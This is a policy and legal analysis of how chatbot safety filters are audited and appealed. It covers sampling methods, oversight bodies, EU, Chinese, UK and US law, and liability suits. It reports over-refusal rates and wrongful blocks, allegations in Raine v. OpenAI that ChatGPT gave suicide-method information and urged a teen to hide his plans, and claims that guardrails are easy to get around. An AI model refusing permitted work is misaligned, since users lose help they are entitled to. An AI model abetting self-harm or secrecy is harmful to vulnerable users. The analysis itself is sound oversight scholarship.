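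*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) looks at how platforms could report recall, the share of all harmful content that their moderation catches. Simple random sampling could burden companies far too much, so the paper proposes stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the content into groups, samples some more heavily, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

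For a filter, the groups could be based on the classifier's scores. Suppose a million answers passed and 1,000 of them were harmful, with 900 among the 20,000 answers that scored just below the threshold and 100 among the other 980,000. A simple random sample of 1,825 would find about two harmful answers. If reviewers instead took 1,000 from the group near the threshold, they would find about 45. Each answer in that sample represents 20 in the group, so they would estimate that the group contains 900 harmful answers, give or take about 250.

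They could spend the other 825 reviews on the low-scoring answers, but they would probably find nothing, and that would not rule out more than 3,000 missed harms in that group. The method is therefore good at finding harmful answers that the classifier nearly caught, but poor at finding those it gave low scores, such as answers to requests disguised in a new way. To find these, a provider needs a different detector, reports from outsiders, or people who attack the filter on purpose.

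Auditors also have to look for both harmful outputs the filter missed and acceptable ones it blocked. Citron observes that officials will probably fix a no-fly system after it lets a terrorist board a plane, but not after it flags a four-year-old. If a provider studies only the harms its filter missed, each revision will tend to make the filter stricter.

### Who should do the checking?

A provider that audits itself can choose which results to publish. In *Making Audits Meaningful*, Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require audits of automated moderation because companies disclose so little about how it works. Another possibility is a standing body outside the company.

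The best-known example is the Oversight Board. On October 1, 2026, it published an open letter to the people building AI, titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. The same day, its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on companies that moderate social media with language models. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system of this kind. It asked the public how companies should test and audit such systems, when a human should take over, and how appeals should work. Its guidance will concern social media posts, but chatbot filters raise many of the same questions.

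The Oversight Board (2026) says it can make binding decisions on individual pieces of content and recommendations to which Meta has to respond. Meta doesn't have to carry out the recommendations, and the Board decides only a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, sometimes after months, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. An appeal over a language model's blocked answer would need to be decided much faster. But the Board says Meta has agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of its recommendations, so its influence on policy may matter more than its rulings.

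A body that reviews chatbot filters would therefore do better to audit them than to hear thousands of cases. It would need:

- random samples that it draws itself, so that the company can't pick flattering cases
- the number of requests, blocks and bans in each category, to turn the samples into rates
- the rules, scores, thresholds and filter versions, to trace an error to its cause
- the power to make the company reconsider every decision that a fault affected
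- the right to publish its findings without the company's approval

Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* stresses publication because published decisions create precedents and others can criticise them. But a chatbot user's case usually involves a private conversation, so the appeals body might have to publish a summary instead. It might also have to withhold the filter's exact thresholds to avoid helping attackers.

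A body that can only ask for information may not get any. The Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in five countries, asking whether they had sought users' prompts from AI companies or tried to influence chatbots' answers. Fifteen replied, but none provided the information, and many said they didn't have it (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). AI companies publish some figures on government requests for user data but very little about what governments wanted.

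The other difficulty is the Board's independence. Asare-Kyei, a member, acknowledges that Meta created and funds it. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the members to resign after Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without consulting the Board. The coalition said Meta had given up any pretence of oversight. Meta has since provided additional funding, and the Board praised the company for accepting more public scrutiny than other companies have. The coalition and the Board may both be right, because a company can fund criticism of its individual decisions and still ignore its critics when it makes major ones.

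If several AI companies funded such a body, it would depend less on any one of them, but it could still hesitate to offend them as a group. Fixed payments agreed years in advance would help, because a company couldn't cut them after a harsh report. Just Security proposes several layers of oversight instead of one institution: independent boards, campaign groups, university laboratories and councils of users. If one goes easy on a company, another may still hold it to account.

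### Using appeals to guide audits

Douek accepts that individual mistakes can be an early sign of a failing system, and an appeal has already led to a wider audit. Facebook removed a user's post that was nearly identical to one from the broadcaster Al Jazeera. After the user appealed, the Oversight Board ruled that Facebook should not have removed the post. It also recommended an independent examination of whether Facebook's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew, including its automated moderation, was unbiased. Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine* notes that this was narrower than campaigners had wanted. One of them, the human rights group Mnemonic, had asked for a full public audit.

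A chatbot provider could do this routinely. Suppose 40 immunologists complain in the week after a filter update. The provider can't tell from these complaints how often the filter errs, but it could draw 400 random blocks on immunology questions and have people review them. If most were wrongful, it could correct the filter and tell everyone affected, including users who never complained. Choosing the cases at random also protects the provider from manipulation. Keller warns that trolls could use floods of frivolous appeals to push a platform into changing its rules, but here they could at most make the provider check a subject where the filter works well.

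Confirmed mistakes can then become tests. Citron recommends that agencies keep a collection of varied cases with known correct outcomes and run the software on them before launch, while introducing it and after every policy change. A provider could add the immunologists' questions to such a collection, along with harmful requests that the filter must still block. It would have to keep adding new cases and hide some of them from the filter's developers, who could otherwise tune the filter to pass the tests without improving it on other requests.

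## What does the law require of providers?

China comes closest to requiring providers to use a collection of test questions. Its national standard makes them check that their models answer permitted questions as well as refuse forbidden ones. European Union law gives users strong rights to reasons and appeals, but these rights were designed for services such as social media and probably don't cover most blocked answers. British law requires a complaints process for some chatbots. American law mostly lets providers decide what to refuse.

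### What European law gives users of online services

The EU's Digital Services Act covers intermediaries, which are services that transmit, temporarily copy or store information that their users provide. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, places additional duties on some kinds of intermediary, so users' rights depend on which kind they are using.

Article 14 requires all intermediaries to describe their moderation in their terms of service, including any decisions made by algorithms, and to apply their restrictions proportionately and with regard for users' freedom of expression. Article 15 requires them to report on their moderation at least once a year and to include the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Most small companies don't have to publish these reports.

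Hosting services, which store information for their users, have a further duty under Article 17. If they restrict content or an account because they consider the user's information illegal or against their terms, they must give the user a statement of reasons. It has to contain:

- what the service restricted and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated tools to find the content or make the decision
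- the law or contract term involved, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can contest the decision

Article 17 requires the statement to be as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow. Anthropic's API usually gives a category and one vague sentence about a block, which would fall well short of this requirement if Article 17 applied to it.

An online platform is a hosting service that also makes its users' content available to the public, as Facebook does. Article 20 gives users of a platform at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a removal or a ban. The platform must give a reasoned decision, and qualified staff must supervise it, so software can't decide the complaint alone. Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. It charges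 the user little or nothing, and the platform pays its fees if the user wins.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the work of one such body, which hears disputes about removed posts and suspended accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. The body doesn't cover chatbots, so a banned ChatGPT user can't take a case there.

Article 18 also affects review after the fact, because it requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to. This threshold seems lower than the "imminent and credible risk" in OpenAI's own criteria, since a crime can be likely without being imminent. If ChatGPT's conversations count as hosted information, OpenAI may have to report some European users it would not report under its own criteria.

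### Why a blocked answer may fall outside the Act

Articles 17 and 20 apply to restrictions on information "provided by" the user. The pharmacist provided the safety report and the request, but the model wrote the summary that the filter withheld. The provider can therefore argue that it restricted only its own text.

That argument is weaker if the filter stops the request because of the uploaded report. The provider is then limiting its service because of something the user supplied, and Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part". However, Article 17 applies only if the provider acted because it considered the material illegal or against its terms. OpenAI tells users that its safety notices don't mean it has decided they broke the rules. A provider with a wide safety margin could make the same point, because it knowingly blocks requests that are probably harmless. The more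 a provider deliberately overblocks, the easier it may be for it to argue that it doesn't have to explain its decisions. A court might well reject this reasoning, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

The table gives one plausible reading of the Act.

| What the provider does | Must it give reasons under Article 17? | Can the user complain under Articles 20 and 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a custom chatbot that a user published in its store | Probably | Probably |
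| Bans an account because of the user's prompts | Yes, if the service counts as hosting | Only if it counts as an online platform |
| Blocks a request because of an uploaded file | Arguable | Arguable, and only on an online platform |
| Withholds an answer that the model wrote | Probably not | Probably not |
| Trains the model to refuse | Probably not | Probably not |

The Act therefore helps most with bans, which are also the decisions most worth appealing, and least with repeated errors, such as a biologist getting the same wrongful block every day.

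### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. In its report for May to December 2025, it excludes the model's trained behaviour and the "prompt classifiers" that it counts as part of this built-in protection. It does report account enforcement, and says that its search supplier blocks web addresses with illegal or forbidden content at its direction. On this view, hiding a web page from Claude's search results is moderation under the Act, but declining to write a paragraph on the same subject isn't.

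OpenAI reads the Act more broadly. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers, along with search, custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't specify which. It also counts warnings as service suspensions, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access.

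A wider scope hasn't made refusals visible. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026) lists its enforcement actions, such as account restrictions, limits on sharing and blocked search results, but doesn't include refused or withheld answers. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of its reasons for taking action, whereas under Article 17 a hosting service "shall" give them. The page is written for users everywhere, so Europeans may get more than it promises.

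Even the duties that clearly apply can disappoint users. Article 12 of the DSA requires intermediaries to offer a way of contacting them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat as the contact point for European users, then a phone number with an American toll-free prefix. Whether this satisfies Article 12 may depend on whether a person answers the phone.

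Hosting services must also let people report illegal content, confirm that they received the report and tell the person what they decided. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's European reporting form with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Only one of its reports of harmful content got a response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Harmful content isn't always illegal, so the test doesn't prove 19 breaches of the Act, but it does suggest that a provider can have a reporting form without a working complaints process.

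### The argument over chatbot answers

The law gives intermediaries their own regime, with protection from some liability, because they handle other people's content and don't act as editors. The case against applying this regime to chatbot answers starts from that reason. Bassini (2025) points out in *Speech without a Speaker* that generative AI helps produce content that no third party created. In Bassini's view, legislators did not have such systems in mind, and there is no solid basis for treating them as search engines under the Act.

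Supporters of coverage reply that chatbots store what users type, and Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* argues that they therefore neatly fit the definition of a hosting service. This argument works for the prompts, but the model's answers are not information the user provided. An email company that hosts its customers' messages is still the author of its own newsletter. The article also concedes that the present duties don't require providers to explain why a chatbot produced a particular output.

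Treating chatbots as search engines is a more promising approach. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which seems to cover a chatbot that looks up several pages and summarises them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, add that the EU's AI Act explicitly anticipates chatbots that search the web and combine several sources in one answer. They cite a figure of 46% for the share of ChatGPT queries that use search.

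Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even answers given without a search could fall under the definition of a search engine, because a model trained on much of the internet serves the same need as an index. That stretches the definition a long way, since a model answering from memory doesn't search any websites. They acknowledge that the Act also counts a search engine's users by whether people have seen information "indexed and presented" to them.

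Even if a chatbot counts as a search engine, it is unclear whether its users are entitled to reasons, because Article 17 binds hosting services and the Act doesn't specify whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is, because search engines store queries to personalise their results and several provisions treat them together with online platforms. They also note that the Council proposed listing search engines separately, with the liability rules for caching services, but the proposal failed. They infer that lawmakers meant search engines to fit an existing category, though lawmakers may instead have left a difficult question open.

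Even if search engines are hosting services, Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which make users' information available to the public. ChatGPT doesn't make private prompts public. Lorente and Gardhouse consider it a hybrid, mainly because users can publish custom chatbots. This is a good reason to let creators appeal the removal of their chatbots, but a weak reason to extend appeals to everyone whose question a filter blocks.

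Other writers rely on the purpose of the Act. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that excluding ChatGPT would put form above function, because people increasingly use it in place of a search engine. The article also cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year.

In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Palumbo propose that chatbot providers accept the Digital Services Act's duties in return for some of the protection from liability that hosts have. They admit that the Act isn't a natural fit but think it would fill a gap. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply before a company builds a model into a product, while safeguards such as output filters and warnings to users are often part of the finished product.

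Ershad (2026) proposes a new category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries". This seems the simplest solution, because lawmakers could decide directly what users who are refused should get. There is a fairly strong case that the present text covers search results and bans, but only a weak one that it covers answers a model generates from its training alone.

### ChatGPT's status since August 2026

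On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search. For the six months to the end of September, OpenAI put the figure at 185.6 million, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. Hajdari (2026) notes in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation.

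OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for fundamental rights, elections, public security and users' mental health, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits and share data with researchers. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function, because the Act covers risks from systems related to the designated service. Il Sole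 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points to legal complications in the decision, since the Act is limited to intermediaries.

The designation doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform, so it creates no right to appeal against a refused answer. It could still help refused users indirectly, through audits of ChatGPT's filters. Fundamental rights include the freedom to receive information, so a risk assessment that ignored wrongful blocks would be incomplete. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data to study such risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures are adequate. For example, a researcher could ask for a sample of blocked requests in several languages and measure how many were harmless.

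### Two other European rights that rarely help

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but only if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan might. Where such decisions are allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Blocking a summary of a safety report would probably not affect the user enough for these rules to apply.

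The rule is more likely to cover an account ban. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied it to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts with little more than symbolic human involvement. Those drivers had lost their income, and a freelancer who depends on a chatbot for work could make a similar argument. A hobbyist who can switch to another chatbot probably couldn't.

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for significant decisions that rely on certain "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. An ordinary chatbot's safety filter isn't one of these systems. If an employer uses a language model to reject a job applicant, the applicant may be entitled to an explanation, but the Act doesn't entitle a novelist to one when the same model refuses to write a scene.

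### China requires refusals and limits them

China imposes a direct duty to filter. Under the government's draft rules of April 2023, companies would have to reflect "socialist core values", publish nothing that undermined national unity or state power, and keep their models from making negative statements about the nation's leaders (Sunstein, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*).

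China's final rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. They keep the requirement to uphold socialist core values and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads obscenity, among other things. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must keep records and warn them or restrict, suspend or end their access. An American company, by contrast, mostly decides for itself whether to retrain a filter that missed harmful content.

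The Measures also require providers to have an accessible complaints system, publish how they handle complaints and how long it takes, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the result. A user could presumably complain about a wrongful block. But the Measures don't require providers to give reasons for each refusal or offer a review by anyone outside the company, so the complaints system is much weaker than the European right to challenge a platform's decision.

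China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets numerical tests for the duty to filter. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 drawn at random from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

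Limiting wrongful refusals is sensible, and American and European law has no such limit. But this limit is loose, because a model can refuse 15 of 300 permitted questions (5%) and still pass. If one request in 10,000 were forbidden, as in the earlier example, only about 0.2% of such a model's refusals would be correct. Fable 5's rate of 0.49% on claude.ai was about a tenth of the limit, although Anthropic measured it on different questions.

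The quota also doesn't protect criticism of the government. The permitted questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid them all. But in a separate test, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A model can pass both tests by answering questions about Chinese history with the official account. Users who want a different account then don't get a refusal, which would have shown them that they need to look elsewhere.

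Chinese services enforce the rules both in the model and in the software around it. When people asked DeepSeek's app about sensitive subjects in early 2025, an answer sometimes appeared and was then replaced by a message saying the question was beyond the app's scope. This looks like the asynchronous filtering that Microsoft and Amazon offer. People who ran DeepSeek's downloadable model on their own computers avoided the app's filter, but the model could still refuse or repeat official positions because of its training.

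### Britain's complaint duties

The Online Safety Act requires a complaints process on services where users share content and on services that search the web. On a sharing service, users can complain if the provider takes down their content, warns them or bans them. On a search service, a person responsible for a website can complain if the provider has removed or demoted it. A blocked chatbot answer fits neither case well, because the user didn't post it and no website owner is trying to have it restored.

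A user can also complain if a provider uses "proactive technology", which includes software that looks for illegal or harmful content, in a way that the provider's published terms don't describe. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (July 2026) lists classifiers and reasoning models as proactive technology and offers a form for such complaints. This is probably the closest thing in British law to challenging the filter itself. But the user has to show that the company broke its own terms by the way it used the filter, which will rarely be possible if those terms describe filtering in a broad sentence or two.

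OpenAI aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, though complex reports may take longer. It will contact the sender again only if it needs more information or has more to share. Someone who hears nothing after two weeks therefore can't tell whether OpenAI rejected the complaint or hasn't read it.

The Act left out many chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content, as Ofcom found when it looked into Grok. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by putting all AI chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. These duties are meant to keep illegal answers from reaching users, so extending them would mean more filtering. Users whose requests are refused would gain a right to appeal only if the Act's complaint duties were also extended to these chatbots and covered refusals. Those duties barely cover refusals by chatbots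 already under the Act.

### The First Amendment and American refusals

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American user can't rely on it to sue a chatbot company for refusing to answer. But it limits what the government can make the company do. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech on their behalf. An official who threatened a provider until it blocked criticism of the president would therefore risk breaking the law, even though the provider could lawfully have chosen the same filter on its own.

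Some filtering duties would be easy to defend. Sunstein argues that speech the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as extortion, criminal solicitation, false commercial advertising and some libel, stays unprotected when it comes from AI. Congress could probably require developers to stop their models from spreading such material, but the law would need to be specific. Sunstein thinks a law that simply banned generative AI from producing unprotected speech might be too vague, because the case law on what counts as unprotected is extremely complex.

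A provider would also struggle to apply such a law consistently. In April 2023, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for an advertisement falsely claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer, and it refused. On the same day, it wrote an advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer.

US law is unsettled on whether the Constitution protects ordinary chatbot answers. Users may have a right to receive what a model writes, even though the model isn't a person with opinions to express. Sunstein considers this right crucial and argues that it should stop the government from suppressing particular viewpoints, though he notes that the courts haven't resolved the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

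Bassini reaches a similar conclusion about Europe. When Turkey blocked YouTube, the European Court of Human Rights let people who used the site challenge the order, although it hadn't targeted them. By the same logic, a chatbot's users might be able to challenge a state order to censor it. However, Bassini separates coverage from protection, so a court would have to scrutinize a law against defamatory output but might well uphold it.

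Free speech law may also protect a provider's decision to refuse a request. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms engage in expression when they choose and arrange posts. A chatbot provider could argue that choosing what its model will write is at least as expressive, so the government can't force it to produce a political flyer. The case also concerned state rules that made large platforms explain individual removals, and the court said that judges must ask whether such a duty unduly burdens the platform's expression. Courts would probably ask the same about a law that required reasons for every refused answer, and a short automatic notice would be easier to defend than a full explanation of each block.

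No general federal law entitles chatbot users to a reason or an appeal when a request is refused. The main federal rule on political bias applies to the government's own purchases. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and guidance from that December says agencies should give their users a way to report outputs that break these principles. Civil servants may therefore have a formal way to report a biased refusal at work that they lack when using a chatbot at home.

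State laws have concentrated on harmful answers. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain measures against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of those measures. They must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. New York has a similar law. Neither law entitles users to an explanation when a safeguard blocks something harmless. Texas requires large social media platforms to give notice and hear appeals when they remove posts, but its definition of a platform covers only services where users communicate with each other, so it doesn't fit an ordinary chatbot.

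### The four systems compared

| | Duty to filter | Duty to explain a refused answer | Right to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No general duty to monitor. ChatGPT must reduce major risks from January 2027, and bans cover some sexual images | Doubtful for answers. Hosting services must explain bans based on what users provided | Strong on online platforms, with human supervision and an outside body. Doubtful for chatbot answers |
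| China | Yes, with test quotas for refusals | No specific duty | Complaint to the provider, which must respond |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for illegal content on services the Act covers. The government plans to include all chatbots | No specific duty | Complaint to the provider, mainly about removed content, bans or misuse of filtering technology |
| United States | No general duty. Some states require safeguards against self-harm content on companion chatbots | No general duty | No general right |

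## Who answers for a filter's errors?

A user whose request is refused has little to sue over in any of these four systems, but the family of someone who died after a chatbot gave harmful advice may have a claim worth millions. American courts are now deciding how strong such claims are, and their decisions will affect how strictly providers filter.

### Negligence, product liability and the price of a block

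In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. One American test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. It compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose a stricter filter would cost $C$ and reduce the chance of a harm $H$ by $\Delta p$. Going without it is negligent if

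$$C < \Delta p \cdot H.$$

The cost of a stricter filter should include the extra wrongful blocks. Suppose that each year the filter would prevent one death, which a court values at $10 million, and wrongly block two million more conversations. If each block costs the user $1, the total is $2 million and the provider should have used the filter. If each costs $10, the total is $20 million and it was reasonable not to use it. In principle, then, negligence law doesn't reward over-blocking. But a jury that sees the dead person's family in court may hardly think about the blocked users, who aren't there.

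Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable without having been careless. The plaintiff has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, often by describing a safer design the maker could have used. But courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

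In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. But according to Mondaq, a legal news site, the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties settled before the court had to rule further. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings.

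The idea of a safer design is also hard to apply to language models. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. A safer design is much easier to argue for with a filter, because a plaintiff can name the exact change that would have made it safer, such as a lower threshold.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

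Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* they bring seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT gave him technical information about methods, urged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

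The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, according to the parents. They say the system gave a score of 0% to his last photograph, which showed what he was about to use.

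That 0% would be an ordinary missed harm, because the classifier failed to recognise the content. The 377 flags point to a different failure, in which, if the allegations are right, the classifier worked but nothing happened as a result. Even a 90% threshold would have been triggered 23 times, so the problem would have been that OpenAI had no effective response to a flag. The parents still have to prove that these scores existed at the time and that OpenAI could have acted on them.

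They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. The refusal they quote reads like one the model wrote itself, so it doesn't show that a filter could have cut off Adam's conversations. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. Avoiding flat refusals here is reasonable, since a suicidal person who gets an error message may have nobody else to talk to, but that doesn't justify helping with a method.

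The parents also cite OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly when testers sent single prompts, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. If the company knew this before April 2025, the negligence claim is much stronger.

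OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals help OpenAI show that it took some care, but they also suggest that the model repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversations.

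OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The terms of most AI tools make users responsible for what they type and what they get back. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025). A court seems unlikely to give such terms much weight when the user was 16 and the company's model wrote the replies.

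In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine. The litigation was continuing in December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

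### The eight states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, helped with violence and suicide, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI released models without enough testing.

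These are mainly consumer protection cases, in which a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that a particular answer caused a death. That lets the state avoid the argument over causation that dominates *Raine*. A provider's public statements about its filters can therefore matter as much as how well the filters work.

The Raines cite an OpenAI claim that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. A company could therefore publish a true accuracy figure that misleads parents about how much harmful content its filter catches.

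The states want court orders forcing OpenAI to change ChatGPT, plus civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replies that no system can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that rules should cover the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate it. But the states doubt that the current version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

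The cases have just begun. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and could disagree. OpenAI may also settle, as Meta did in August when it agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children. A settlement could change how ChatGPT's filters work without a court deciding what the law requires.

### A defamation claim that failed

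Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the First Amendment doesn't protect defamation, so it doesn't bar a claim over a chatbot's false statement about a real person. The plaintiff still has to show that somebody was legally at fault.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Mark Walters, an American radio host, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that he had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the company won without a trial. The judge decided that a reader in the journalist's position couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document and OpenAI warns users about errors. The judge also found no evidence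 that OpenAI had been negligent, and no harm to Walters that a court could compensate.

A filter could hardly have caught the false accusation in *Walters v. OpenAI*, because nothing in its wording shows that it is false. The case suggests that warning users about errors is often enough for a provider to avoid liability, and a warning is much cheaper than checking facts. The result might differ if a reader believed the accusation and acted on it, or if the provider ignored the accused person's request for a correction.

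### Does Section 230 protect the provider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why Americans usually can't sue Facebook over a user's post. But the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of embezzlement, the company that built it seems to fit that description. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI writes.

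A provider could reply that the words came from the user's prompt and from other people's writing in the training data. This argument is stronger when the chatbot quotes a web page than when it composes an answer. As of May 2026, National Law Review still listed Section 230 as a defence that AI companies might raise, so the question was unsettled.

Plaintiffs can try to avoid the law by suing over design. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's social media addiction after her lawyers challenged the platforms' addictive features rather than the posts, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. A claim that OpenAI ignored its own flags is also about design.

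Lyons argues that this relabelling shouldn't defeat First Amendment protection. In *Garcia*, the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, so Lyons says courts should apply strict scrutiny, a test that few restrictions on speech survive. One answer is that a duty to act on repeated flags wouldn't suppress any opinion. But the classifier flags messages because of what they say, so it is hard to separate the design from the content.

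Section 230 also protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable". This part of the law doesn't mention who wrote the material, so it may cover a provider that blocks its own model's answer. If courts read both parts this way, a provider would have immunity for the answers it withholds but not for those it shows.

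A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a security company couldn't claim this immunity if it had blocked a rival's software to hurt that rival. Anthropic's filter on building competing AI models might therefore be harder to defend than its filter on pathogens, although Anthropic could cite its safety reasons. The immunity would matter only if a user had a legal claim in the first place.

### Europe's new liability rules

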